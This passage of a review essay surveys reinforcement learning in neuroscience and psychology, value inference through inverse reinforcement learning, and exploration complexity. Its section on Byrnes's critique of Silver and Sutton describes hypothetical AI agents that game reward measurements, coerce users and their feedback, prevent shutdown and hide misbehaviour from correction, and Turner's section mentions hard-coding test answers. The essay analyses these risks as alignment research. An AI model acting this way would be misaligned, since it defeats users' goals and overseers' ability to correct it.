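The main reservation is that the researchers left out eight mice in which they had aimed for the tail, because the signal responded to reward, which other groups had not seen in that region. They imaged the brains of six of these mice to confirm that the fibres had missed the tail. Leaving the mice out was sensible, but it makes the absence of reward responses in the remaining mice weaker evidence. Laboratories also disagree about what else the signal contains. *Nigrostriatal dopamine pathway regulates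 auditory discrimination behavior* reports no sign of reward prediction errors in the auditory part of the striatum either, but it reports responses to the tones, which Greenstreet's group did not find. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the tail responds to threats, and Greenstreet's group saw this in their own mice.

A value-free signal cannot replace reward learning in this task. In simulations, a learner with only action prediction errors never improved, because it started with random choices and kept repeating them. A learner with reward prediction errors mastered the task, and one with both mastered it faster. In mice, switching off the tail's output neurons had no significant effect on choices early in training, but it began to have a consistent effect once the mice were right more than about 65 per cent of the time. Greenstreet and colleagues think mice first find the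 right action through reward and then store it through repetition.

### Why habit and memory can pass for reinforcement learning

RL models have been popular in psychology because they fit people's choices fairly well, but researchers have long known of exceptions. In 2014 Hanan Shteingart and Yonatan Loewenstein reviewed evidence that people depart from standard RL models even in very simple tasks. Later work, such as *Reward learning and working memory*, found that short-term memory contributes to performance on typical reward-learning tasks.

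Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, argues that in one such task people show no sign of standard RL once their working memory is taken into account. She analysed seven datasets from 594 people, including children and patients with schizophrenia. In the main version of the task, a person sees one picture at a time, presses one of three keys, and then sees whether the key was right. The right key for each picture never changes. The number of pictures to learn varies from two to six, and each appears 10 to 15 times, mixed in with the others.

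A standard RL learner keeps a separate value for every combination of picture and key, so the number of pictures doesn't affect how fast it learns about each one. But people are close to perfect with two or three pictures and improve only gradually with six. Working memory explains the difference, because it records a result at once but holds only a few items and soon loses them. With six pictures, people have to rely more on a slower process, which researchers had assumed was RL.

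Collins tested the assumption by looking at which mistakes people made. Each picture had two wrong keys. Suppose B is right, and someone has already pressed A three times and never pressed C. If every value starts at 1/3 and the learning rate is 0.2, an RL learner's value for A falls to 0.27, then 0.21, then 0.17. Its value for C is still 0.33, so if it makes another mistake, it should usually press C. With few pictures, people tended to avoid the mistakes they had already made. But in four of the five data sets that went up to six pictures, this tendency vanished when there were six. In two data sets, it reversed late in learning with the larger sets of pictures, and people became more likely to repeat an old mistake than to make the other one.

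People were not simply pressing keys at random when they had many pictures to learn, because enough randomness to hide the tendency would also have made them much less accurate than they were. A slow process that learns only from successes can't explain the result either. It would make people no more likely to choose A than C, but working memory still contributes a little with six pictures and would steer them away from A. To cancel that out, the slow process has to push them towards A.

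The best-fitting model therefore had a slow process that strengthens the link between the picture and whichever key the person presses, whether the feedback is "right" or "wrong". After three wrong presses of A, the link rises from 0.33 to 0.66 instead of falling to 0.17. Collins describes this process as habit-like, and it closely resembles the learning that Greenstreet's group attributes to the tail of the striatum in mice.

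A habit like this can't learn the right answers on its own, and in her simulations it did no better than chance. But suppose working memory leads someone to press the right key 60 per cent of the time and each of two wrong keys 20 per cent of the time. The strengths of the links then drift towards 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The habit now favours the right key too, so the person presses it more often, which strengthens the habit further. This looks like gradual learning from reward. Many experiments offer only two options, and with only one possible mistake, researchers can't check whether people avoid the mistake they have made more often.

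The result also held when feedback was less reliable, with the right key producing positive feedback on 92 or 77 per cent of presses. This version matters because averaging over many rewards, as RL does, is more useful when any single outcome can be misleading. But only 34 people took part in it.

Collins acknowledges that a model with working memory, habit and RL can also reproduce the pattern of mistakes, although it fits these data less well than the model without RL. RL might contribute more in other tasks, and some form of it that she did not test might explain the mistakes. People still learn from reward in her model, because working memory uses the feedback, and without working memory the habit would have nothing useful to copy. For these tasks, she rules out a model in which working memory is backed up only by the slow averaging of rewards that psychologists usually mean by RL.

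A further test of her account would be to occupy people's working memory almost completely with a second task. They should hardly learn at all if habit is the only other process, but should still learn slowly if RL is also at work.

### Replacing a model's parts one by one

In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) replaced parts of an RL model with neural networks, which can learn almost any rule from enough data, and looked at which replacements improved the model's predictions.

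The researchers had 862 people choose repeatedly among four options, which gave about 618,000 choices. Each choice earned between 1 and 100 points, and the number of points each option offered drifted over time. They fitted every model to 80 per cent of the people and tested it on others, so a more flexible model could not score better just by memorising the data.

| Model | What it can use | Choices predicted |
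|---|---|---|
| Best standard RL model | One value per option, which it updates by the delta rule, plus forgetting and a tendency to repeat or switch | 60.6% |
| RL model with networks | The same information, but with any update rule | 60.8% |
| Networks with context | Also what it has learned about the other options | 65.4% |
| Networks with memory | A separate memory of past rewards and a separate memory of past actions | 68.3% |
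| Unrestricted network | Any combination of past rewards and actions | 68.3% |

Guessing would predict 25 per cent of choices. Allowing the model to use any update rule improved its predictions by only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant, and the rule that the networks learned was close to the delta rule. So if people kept just one value for each option, the delta rule would be about as good a description as any. But they seem to remember more than that. Letting the model use information about the other options added 4.6 points, and giving it a richer memory added another 2.9, which brought it level with the unrestricted network.

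People were more likely to stay with an option whose rewards had risen, as if they expected the rise to continue. The models with context or memory reproduced this preference, but the standard model showed the opposite one. Suppose one option gave 40 points and then 60, while another gave 80 and then 60. If both values start at 50 and the learning rate is 0.5, the delta rule gives the first option a value of 52.5 and the second a value of 62.5, so the standard model is more likely to stay with the second.

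In the best hybrid model, an option's new value depends on the latest reward and the memory of earlier ones, but not on the option's previous value, so the model never computes a reward prediction error. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* reaches a related conclusion. It used AI to search for programs that predict people's choices. The resulting program worked as well when the latest reward simply replaced the chosen option's old value, as in working memory, although the update had at first looked like the delta rule. The values of the other options did change gradually. Both analyses used the same choices, so they are not independent evidence.

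These results apply most directly to tasks like this one. Eckstein and colleagues fitted a single model to everyone, and they acknowledge that differences between people may account for some of the improvement. They also paid people £12 an hour regardless of their points, so the points may not have been very rewarding. But the experiment does show that no change to the update rule would be enough to explain these choices if the model still had only one value and one record of repetition for each option.

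A good fit doesn't show that the brain runs an RL algorithm. The standard RL model's 60.6 per cent would have looked like a good fit if nobody had tried the networks, and Collins's simulations show that a process with no reward in its equation can produce RL-like choices. The same caution applies to her habit model and to the networks, because models that nobody has tried yet may fit as well or better.

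This objection also applies to many brain-imaging studies, because researchers often fit an RL model to people's choices and then look for brain activity that follows the model's errors. Pessiglione and colleagues did this with the striatum. But someone who only remembered winning £1 on the last trial would also be surprised to get nothing on the next one, so activity that follows the model's errors might reflect surprise based on working memory. The monkey recordings from the 1990s are less open to this objection, because researchers saw the bursts and dips in the firing of single neurons before anyone fitted a model to the monkeys' choices.

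## What each account implies about human values and how to infer them

Two people can make the same choices for different reasons. In Collins's task, someone might keep pressing a key because it has been rewarded, or because they have already pressed it many times. This ambiguity complicates two approaches to value alignment. Some researchers hope to give AI systems good values by copying whatever gives people theirs, but they disagree about what that is. Others want AI systems to infer what people value from what they do, which requires an assumption about why they do it.

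### Innate drives as the source of values

Byrnes thinks human values begin with reward. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes the brain as having a reward function made up of innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. He places it mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Other parts of the brain, including the cortex and the basal ganglia, then learn over a lifetime which thoughts and actions satisfy those drives.

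Hunger and pain don't explain kindness, so Byrnes adds social drives. *Reward Function Design* (2025) discusses two of them. "Sympathy Reward" responds to a friend's happiness or suffering, even when the friend is far away and the person only believes the friend feels that way. "Approval Reward" comes from impressing people one admires and, more faintly, from imagining that they are impressed. A woman whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when she puts on a pair, even when nobody sees her. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised if some people imagined approval like this 10,000 times a day. If he is right, this would help explain why people often follow rules that nobody enforces.

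Byrnes presents these ideas as hypotheses that need much more experimental support, such as maps of the brain's wiring. Like proposed drives for curiosity or mastery, they need evidence beyond the behaviour they are meant to explain.

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, also uses social drives to explain imitation, and argues that people imitate others because they want to. You are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A language model in its first stage of training needs no such motive to imitate, because its prediction of the next word can serve directly as its output. But a person who predicts a friend's next word is predicting a sound, and still has to find the muscle commands to say it.

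### The reward function that nobody can write

Byrnes wrote that piece in reply to "Welcome to the Era of Experience", a 2025 preprint in which David Silver and Richard Sutton predict that AI agents will gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Byrnes agrees with the prediction but not with their plan for making such agents do what people want.

Silver and Sutton propose using a neural network as the reward function. The network would combine measurements from the world to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, for example, the reward might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust how it combines the measurements.

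Byrnes objects that an agent can raise such measurements in ways the user would hate. It could strap the user's step counter to a paint-shaking machine. A more capable agent could force the user to exercise all day and stop anyone from switching it off. Feedback doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could also pressure the user into giving good feedback. A network that chooses cleverly among combinations of a hundred measurements doesn't help either if pursuing any combination too hard leads to disaster, a situation he calls a "100-dimensional snake pit".

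Punishing bad behaviour has a similar flaw. A programmer may want to penalise lying, but the penalty applies only when someone detects the lie, so in effect it penalises getting caught.

Engineers already deal with badly chosen rewards by watching what an agent does and changing the reward when it misbehaves. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to foresee the correction and hide whatever would prompt it. Silver is less worried, though he doesn't claim to have the answers. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver suggests that a system that aims at human well-being and notices people's distress would change its behavior before it did great harm.

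Byrnes makes a strong case against the plan as Silver and Sutton describe it, because they don't explain how to stop the agent from manipulating its own measurements. He has less support for the claim that every reward function anyone has proposed would produce an agent willing to kill people, which depends on how systems that don't exist yet would generalise from their training. His main reason for hope is that most people care about others. If the brain learns from reward, then some reward function can produce an agent that cares, even though nobody knows how to write that function.

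### Does a learner want its reward?

Alex Turner, another AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that reward shapes a learner without becoming its goal. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever in the robot led to the action, perhaps a tendency to look for rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no obvious reason to take control of it. Training has strengthened its tendencies to deal with rubbish, and pressing the button for itself would gradually turn it into a robot that cares about buttons and no longer picks up rubbish.

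Training favours whichever robot collects the most reward, but Turner argues that it need not eventually produce one that seeks reward, because it equally favours robots that seek anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal is the only red object in a maze, a robot that seeks red objects will score as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution likewise selected our ancestors for how many descendants they left, but few people make that their aim in life.

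Byrnes accepts part of this. He points out that many people refuse a highly rewarding drug because they don't want to become addicted. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, and so change their rewards to match what they value. In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, he says the way to predict whether someone will take cocaine is to ask whether the thought of taking it appeals to her, not whether the drug would reward her.

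A learner that doesn't want reward can still be dangerous. For example, a robot that cares only about putting rubbish in bins might empty the bins so that it can fill them again. Turner distinguishes wanting a high score for its own sake from finding an unintended way to get one, as when a program hard-codes the answers to its tests. His argument is about wanting the score, whereas much of Byrnes's is about unintended ways of getting it. Turner also limited his argument to algorithms that adjust a policy directly from reward, without planning. It is less certain to hold for the agents Byrnes worries about, which search for plans with high predicted reward.

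Wants can also change without any new reward. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx describes someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories and then wants it less. He suggests that a reward is evidence about what is valuable, which a person can combine with other evidence. Model-based reinforcement learning could also explain this case if the person already disliked gaining weight, so the example counts against learning from reward alone more than against reward as the original source of the want.

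### Values from other people

A third view is that people acquire many of their values by imitation and teaching. Henrich's seal hunters copy their elders' techniques, and they could learn their elders' rules for sharing the meat the same way. This would explain why neighbouring societies can disagree about what is polite, sacred or disgusting even though their members share much the same innate drives.

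Byrnes replies that parents are in a poor position to train their children's values. A parent might praise a child a few times a day, often for the wrong thing, and the child may not enjoy the praise. By his rough figures, a child who likes defiant thoughts could reward itself for them 3,000 times a day, and its parents can't see those thoughts. He also cites evidence that parents' influence on personality mostly fades once children grow up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Myth: Children Raised in Similar Ways Have Similar Personalities* reports that personality correlations are nearly the same for identical twins raised together and those raised apart, which suggests that a shared home contributes little to differences in personality.

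The twin evidence doesn't refute the view that people copy their values. It concerns personality, and it compares people within a population. If every family in a country taught its children that theft is wrong, the lesson could strongly affect all the children without causing any of the differences between them. Children can also copy people other than their parents. Byrnes uses the rapid change in American attitudes to gay marriage as evidence that people keep learning after childhood, but we would also expect millions of people to change their minds in the same direction if they learned from each other.

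The two views can be combined, because innate drives might determine whom people copy, and copying might supply most of the details. Similarly, one reader of Byrnes's post on heritability argued that a child isn't trying to maximise its reward, and that parents and surroundings influence which sources of reward it discovers.

The three views lead to different expectations about AI:

| Where values come from | An AI trained on human text | An AI trained on reward from scratch |
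|---|---|---|
| Innate reward (Byrnes) | Behaves much as people do, so it isn't ruthless by default | Indifferent to people unless its reward function makes it care |
| Whatever reward strengthened (Turner) | Already has the concept of reward, so later rewards could strengthen reward-seeking | Pursues things that accompanied reward in training, and probably not reward itself |
| Imitation and teaching | Absorbs many human values along with the language | Lacks human values unless it also learns from people |

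In 2022, Turner assumed that a learner would acquire other goals before it knew what reward was, as children do. He has since acknowledged that a language model learns about reward from text before it receives any, and he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did then.

The views differ most over what happens when developers train a language model on text and then train it more and more on reward. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes asks readers to imagine sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. He argues that to invent new sciences as people have, the models would have to select ideas by whether they achieve something, and that this selection would gradually override what the models had learned from human text. One commenter replied that people also keep the ideas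 that work, yet their social instincts stop most of them from becoming ruthless, and that a good enough imitator might learn this restraint too. Byrnes doubts that a language model can imitate the way a person grows and changes over months of learning. If he is wrong, his argument is much weaker for AI systems trained on human text.

### Ten dinners at the same restaurant

If an AI system could infer human values from behaviour, nobody would need to reproduce the origin of those values. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) aims to make this inference. An IRL algorithm observes a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it, whereas a reinforcement learning algorithm looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward. Economists do something similar to IRL when they infer a shopper's preferences from her purchases.

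Suppose a diner has eaten at restaurant A ten times and never at restaurant B, and an AI assistant has to guess which she would like better. Assume each restaurant's value to her is a number from 0 to 10, with every value equally likely beforehand.

If she knows both restaurants and always picks the one she prefers, she certainly prefers A. Even if she picked her favourite only 60 per cent of the time, ten visits to A would make it 98 per cent likely that A was her favourite.

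She may instead be a reward learner who has never tried B. Say she expects both restaurants to be worth 5 and picks A by chance the first time. If A is really worth 7 and her learning rate is 0.5, the delta rule raises her estimate of A to 6, then 6.5, then 6.75. Her estimate of B stays at 5, so she keeps going back to A even if B is worth 9. If A were worth less than 5, she would have switched. From her ten visits we can therefore infer only that A is worth between 5 and 10, so there is a 75 per cent chance that she would prefer A. Most reward learners explore a little, but even someone with a one-in-ten chance of trying the other restaurant on each visit would have a 39 per cent chance of never trying it in nine visits.

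If she is an imitator, she goes to restaurant A because her friends do. If the assistant can't infer anything about her tastes from theirs, the chance that she would prefer A is 50 per cent. Her friends may be copying each other too, so the whole group could be eating at a restaurant that none of them would have chosen.

Researchers call the assumed link between what someone wants and what she does a behavioural model. The assistant saw the same ten dinners each time, and changing only the behavioural model moved its answer from near certainty to even odds.

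### Why more observation may not help

A longer record of a person's behaviour may not settle what they value, even if they never make mistakes. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, note that infinitely many reward functions lead to the same optimal policy. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is consistent with having no preferences.

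People do make mistakes, which makes things worse. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that an observer can't separate a person's preferences from her errors by watching her behaviour alone. Write R for her reward function, π for her policy, and p for her planner, which is whatever turns her preferences into actions, mistakes included. The observer sees π and knows that p(R) = π, but at least three explanations always fit:

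- She wants R, and her planner is p.
- She wants the opposite, −R, and her planner gets everything backwards, so that it does with −R what p would do with R.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces π whatever the reward.

For the diner, these mean that she likes A and goes there, that she likes B but reliably picks the wrong restaurant, or that she doesn't care and goes to A by reflex. All three predict the same choice in every situation the observer could set up, so observing more of her behaviour can't distinguish them. But an assistant that accepted the second explanation would book her a table at B.

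Armstrong and Mindermann argued that preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to identify her values. A true account would have to describe both her values and her particular biases, which are complicated. An account in which she always does exactly what she wants can be about as simple, or simpler. They concluded that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and that these can't come from observation alone.

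People infer each other's wants quite well in ordinary life, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, because they bring such assumptions with them. For example, someone who sees a man pat his pockets at his own front door concludes that he has lost his keys, and doesn't consider that he may want to stand outside.

### Helping someone who is still learning

In 2019, Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied a different difficulty, that of assisting someone who doesn't yet know what she likes. In their setting, a person learns about several options from the rewards they give her, while a robot that sees her choices but not her rewards tries to help. They found that a person who does better alone doesn't always do better with the robot's help, because some ways of choosing reveal more about the rewards.

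For example, suppose the diner enjoys 70 per cent of her meals at restaurant A and 50 per cent at restaurant B. If she is fickle, going back after a good meal and switching after a bad one, she enjoys 62.5 per cent of her meals in the long run. If she is methodical, she tries each restaurant five times and then sticks with whichever gave her more good meals, tossing a coin if they tie. She will wrongly settle on B about 26 per cent of the time, but on average she still enjoys about 65 per cent of her later meals.

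An assistant can do more for the fickle diner. Each time she returns or switches, she reveals whether she enjoyed her last meal. An assistant that knows her rule can soon work out that A is better and book it every time, which raises the share of meals she enjoys to 70 per cent. The methodical diner reveals only her final choice, so an assistant can't tell whether she has settled on B through bad luck. But if the assistant wrongly assumed that the fickle diner already knew which restaurant was better and sometimes chose the other by mistake, it would treat her switching as noise and ignore the most useful evidence.

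### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No behavioural model describes a person exactly. The usual ones assume that people choose the best option, or choose better options more often with some randomness. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) asks whether a mostly accurate model is enough to infer a mostly accurate reward function. He derives exact conditions for how far a person's policy can depart from each standard model before the inference goes wrong. In a 2024 paper that the thesis draws on, he and Alessandro Abate concluded that in IRL a very mild error in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

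The discount factor γ shows how this can happen. Suppose a student will give up at most 1 unit of reward now for a qualification that she will receive in 50 months. If her monthly discount factor is 0.95, the qualification must be worth 1/0.95⁵⁰ to her, or about 13 units. An observer who assumes 0.9 will calculate 1/0.9⁵⁰, or about 194. An error of only 0.05 in the discount factor makes the inferred value about 15 times the true value. An assistant that acted on this estimate might press her to sacrifice her health or her friendships for her studies.

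As Skalse points out, an engineer who uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) only to copy a person's behaviour doesn't need to recover the person's true motives, but someone who wants to know what the person values does need to recover them. Accurate predictions of behaviour are therefore weak evidence that a system has correctly inferred anyone's values.

### Assumptions and data that would help

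An assistant can weigh several behavioural models instead of committing to one. If it started by giving the three readings of the diner equal probability and updated on her ten dinners, it would put the chance that she prefers A at 75 per cent. That is low enough to make suggesting B worthwhile, and her reaction would help show which reading is right. An informed optimiser would decline, or go and regret it, while a reward learner might discover a new favourite. If her friends moved to B and she followed them, that would be evidence that she was an imitator.

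Researchers can also estimate people's biases in tasks where they already know the person's goal, such as a game with fixed payoffs. They then have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in other tasks. This assumption needs checking, because the experiments on working memory show that people may learn one way with three pictures and another with six.

Another way to infer people's values is to ask them. People can often say which of two outcomes they prefer even when they couldn't write down a reward function, and developers of language models train reward models on such judgements. Brown and colleagues study the reverse problem, in which a person tests whether a robot's values match hers. They show that if the robot is perfectly rational and its reward is a weighted sum of features that the person knows, a short set of well-chosen preference questions can prove that the values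 match. They also give initial theoretical results in which watching the robot in two carefully designed environments is enough to verify its alignment in infinitely many others. People are not perfectly rational, so neither result applies directly to inferring what people want.

An assistant also shouldn't take every stated goal literally. Inverse reward design, the method behind *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), treats a stated reward function as evidence about the true one. If the diner asks for the restaurant with the shortest queue, she was probably thinking only of decent restaurants, so the assistant shouldn't send her to an empty one that has just failed a hygiene inspection.

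But what people say is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it too. If the diner says she prefers A, the assistant has to assume that she isn't just being polite and isn't mistaken about her own tastes. It also has to decide whether to count her loyalty to her friends as part of what she values. If she would enjoy the food at B more but goes to A for the company, her imitation isn't an error, and an assistant that booked her a table for one at B would have misunderstood what she wanted.

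## Why supervised guarantees fail when the learner must explore

An AI system that knew exactly what people value would still have to learn which actions achieve it. If it could learn this from labelled examples, theorems would give upper bounds on how many examples it needed and how many mistakes it made. Those theorems don't apply if it has to learn by trying actions and observing the rewards, because they assume that the learner also gets information about actions it didn't take.

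### Two guarantees for supervised learning

Suppose a learner has to sort pictures into two kinds. It has 1,024 candidate rules, or hypotheses, one of which is always right. It sees labelled pictures drawn independently from a fixed distribution, throws out every rule that gets a label wrong, and picks any rule that is left. This is the batch setting, in which the learner finishes training before it is used.

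The danger is that a bad rule survives by luck. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than 10 per cent of pictures. The chance that a particular bad rule gets 100 random pictures right is less than 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. There are at most 1,023 bad rules, so the chance that any of them survives is below 2.8 per cent. The general form of this argument is that the learner needs at most about

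(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε

examples to have a probability of at least 1 − δ of ending up with a rule whose error rate is no more than ε. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses. With 1,024 hypotheses, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 99.3, so 100 examples are enough. Because of the logarithm, doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about seven examples.

In Arbital's *Online guarantees and AI control*, Christiano argues that the batch guarantee is almost impossible to use rigorously in practice, because the data a system receives after training usually come from a different distribution than the training data. He prefers online guarantees, which hold for any sequence of data.

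The halving algorithm has such a guarantee. It predicts each label by a majority vote of the remaining rules, then receives the true label and discards the rules that were wrong. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the remaining rules. Ten mistakes are enough to cut 1,024 rules to one, so the algorithm never makes more than ten, even if an opponent chooses the pictures to cause mistakes.

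If no rule is perfect, the learner can try to do nearly as well as the best one. Its regret is how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule in the class. Standard algorithms give a rule less weight each time it errs, instead of discarding it, and keep the expected regret over T predictions below √(½T ln|H|), where |H| is the number of rules. For 10,000 predictions and 1,024 rules, this limit is about 186 extra mistakes.

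These guarantees assume that the class contains a right rule, or at least a good one. In the batch setting, they also assume that the pictures the system sees in use come from the same distribution as the training pictures. The bounds ignore computing time, but the halving algorithm has to check every surviving rule, which it couldn't do for a class as large as the set of all neural networks of a useful size. The most important assumption here is that the learner can score every rule on every example. A single labelled picture tests all 1,024 rules at once, including those the learner would never have used.

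### A lock that gives no clues

Now suppose a lock opens to only one sequence of ten turns, each left or right. Each sequence is a possible policy, so there are again 1,024 candidates. The learner makes all ten turns and then finds out only whether the lock opened.

A failed attempt rules out one sequence but doesn't show which of the other 1,023 is correct. As with the ten buttons, the learner needs about half as many tries as there are candidates (512.5 on average) if it never repeats a sequence, and an average of 1,024 if it forgets its failures. Identifying the sequence takes ten bits of information, but the first try provides only about a hundredth of a bit on average.

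The number of candidates is the same as before, so it can't explain the difference. If the lock clicked after each correct turn, the learner would make at most ten mistakes, because it would know to turn right whenever a left turn produced no click. If the learner could watch a locksmith open the lock once, it wouldn't have to search at all, which is one attraction of imitation.

Christiano explains the difference in terms of off-policy learning, which means evaluating a way of behaving without using it. In supervised learning, the learner sees what happened after each prediction and can tell how well every predictor would have done, so regret grows with the logarithm of the size of the class. In reinforcement learning, the learner may not recognize a good policy until it tries it, so it may have to try each one, and regret generally grows linearly with the size of the class. The lock is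 an extreme case because failing with one sequence gives no evidence about any other.

### Bandit problems

Christiano adds that problems which allow some off-policy learning fall in between. The best-studied examples are bandit problems. Like the learner at the ten buttons, a bandit learner sees the result of only the option it chose, and its choice doesn't affect later rounds.

With K unrelated options, the smallest regret a bandit learner can guarantee over T rounds grows roughly as √(KT). Going from 1,024 options to 4,096 therefore doubles this regret, but raises the corresponding bound for prediction by only 10 per cent. To bring its average regret per round below a fixed level, the bandit learner needs a number of rounds proportional to K.

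Learning is much easier when there are many rules but few actions. Suppose the learner sees a picture, presses one of ten buttons and gets a reward only if that button is correct for that picture. It has 1,024 candidate rules for matching pictures to buttons. If it presses at random, it will be right a tenth of the time, and each success gives it a label. It will therefore get the 100 labels it needs in about 1,000 presses. This is ten times the number of examples supervised learning needs, because there are ten buttons, but the number of presses still grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules.

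| Number of candidates | Labelled pictures needed | Random presses with ten buttons | Average tries at the lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 100 | about 1,000 | 512.5 |
| About 1 million (2²⁰) | 169 | about 1,700 | about 524,000 |
| About 1 billion (2³⁰) | 238 | about 2,400 | about 537 million |

The lock has more turns when there are more candidates, so the last row describes a lock with thirty turns. A random press has a one-in-ten chance of matching what any given rule would have done, so it provides evidence about all the rules. A random sequence of thirty turns has about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given policy. This chance shrinks with every step, so exploration takes many more attempts when the sequence of actions is long.

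Even feedback on every option may not show which was best if the learner's choices affect the feedback. Suppose an assistant books a table at restaurant A, and afterwards the diner gives A 8 points and B 6. By these scores the assistant chose well, but if it had booked B, she might have got to know the menu and given B 9. Christiano distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. The first compares the assistant's choice with the alternatives using the scores she actually gave, while the second uses the scores she would have given after each choice. He notes that the first is usually easier to obtain and thinks it more useful for AI control. However, it would still allow an assistant to keep sending someone to A when B would have made her happier.

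### Exploring a building with a camera

Most tasks have more structure than the lock. A robot in a building with 20 rooms may never get the same camera image twice, but what happens when it moves may depend only on which room it is in. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) study such environments, called block MDPs. Each has a small number of hidden, or latent, states (the rooms), and every observation (an image) belongs to exactly one of them. A decoding function maps each observation to its latent state. The learner knows a class Φ of possible decoding functions, but not which one is correct.

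The supervised counterpart is regression. The learner gets independent pairs of an image and a label of 0 or 1. The label might record whether the robot found a charger in the room. The probability of a 1 depends only on the room, and the learner must predict it from new images with a small average squared error.

In reward-free exploration, by contrast, the learner receives no labels or rewards. It has to find a set of policies that together reach every room with a probability not too far below the highest possible. It could then use those policies to collect data about whatever reward it was given later.

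Earlier work had shown that finding a good policy in a block MDP is at least as hard as regression. To show that exploration can be harder, Golowich and colleagues use a problem from cryptography called learning parity with noise. Someone chooses a secret string of bits. The learner sees random strings, each labeled "odd" or "even" according to the number of places where both it and the secret have a 1, but some of the labels are wrong. If the secret is 1011, the correct label for 1101 is "even", because both strings have a 1 in the first and last places.

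If every answer were right, the learner could find the secret quickly by solving linear equations. When barely more than half are right, the best known algorithms are very slow on long strings. Golowich and colleagues assume that no fast algorithm exists. Roughly, they assume that when a fraction ½ + δ of the answers are right, the time needed grows faster than any power of 1/δ as δ gets very small. Nobody has proved this, but disproving it would mean improving on a well-known algorithm from 2003.

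### How exploring compounds the noise

The simplest version of their construction amounts to a robot in a building with two rooms, 0 and 1. It starts in a random room and can stay or switch once, so it has to know where it started to be sure of ending up in room 0. Each image it sees contains a random string and a parity answer that is right, say, 60 per cent of the time, but the answer is reversed in room 1. The image also contains the encrypted room number, which anyone who knows the secret can read.

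A learner whose labels reveal the room can undo the reversals, which leaves it with ordinary parity answers that are right 60 per cent of the time, 10 points better than chance. An explorer has no labels, but it knows whether it stayed or switched, so it can cancel the reversals by combining the two images from one visit. The combined answer is right if both answers were right or both were wrong, which has a probability of 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The advantage over chance falls from 10 points to 2, and under the assumption about parities, the secret becomes disproportionately harder to find as the advantage shrinks.

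Two steps aren't enough for the full result, because a robot that moves at random still reaches both rooms often. The full construction is more like the lock, with a hidden bit at each step and a counter that goes up if the learner's action matches it. A learner that acts at random will match ten bits in a row only once in 1,024 attempts on average. It can't memorise a winning sequence because the bits change with every attempt, but each observation contains the current bit in encrypted form, so a learner that knew the secret key could match every bit.

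Let H now be the number of steps, A the number of actions and S the number of latent states. Under the assumption about parities, for any constant C there is a family of block MDPs in which reward-free exploration takes at least (HAS log|Φ|)^C times as much computation as regression. No fixed power of the problem's size therefore bounds the extra computation in every case. The formal theorem is slightly weaker, because it shows only that exploration needs either much more time or many more samples than regression.

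### A shortage of computation, not of data

The lock is hard because its learner gets too little information. In a block MDP, the number of attempts a learner needs grows only polynomially with log|Φ| and the numbers of steps, actions and latent states. The OLIVE algorithm achieves this, but it has to keep track of every set of value estimates that fits its data, which is impractical for a rich class. The difficulty is still computational when the formal theorem allows extra samples, because, as Golowich and colleagues point out, a polynomial number is always enough for a learner with unlimited computing power.

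*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) gives a matching bound for regression. With n examples and unlimited computing power, the average squared error can be as low as about (S + log(|Φ|/δ))/n, which is the batch bound with an added term for the number of latent states, S.

The lock doesn't contradict these results. If the learner could see whether its turns so far were correct, the lock would have only about two states per step and would be easy to explore. Because it can't, it has to treat each of the 2,047 possible sequences of turns so far as a separate state. Block MDPs rule out this kind of concealment, because every observation determines the latent state. The theorem shows that exploration can be difficult even without such concealment, if working out the state from the observation takes too much computation.

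Golowich and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their result. Exploration and regression are both very hard in their construction, and the gap between them is small relative to the time each takes. They can't rule out that the square of the time regression takes is always enough for exploration. Their regression learner also needs to succeed only on images the robot could encounter. The theorem covers only exploration without rewards. With rewards, trial and error would take much less time than regression, because the tasks in the construction are short.

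A second theorem, for learning with rewards, uses a different cryptographic assumption. It covers a learner that can call a program to solve any regression problem it poses. For some block MDPs, such a learner still needs exponential time unless the program's error is exponentially small. In these environments, any two fixed sequences of actions lead to the same mix of latent states, so comparing them gives the learner no useful labels. The theorem shows that an efficient regression program wouldn't be enough to make reinforcement learning easy. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning is harder than regression, because regression is also intractable in these environments.

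### When exploring reduces to predicting

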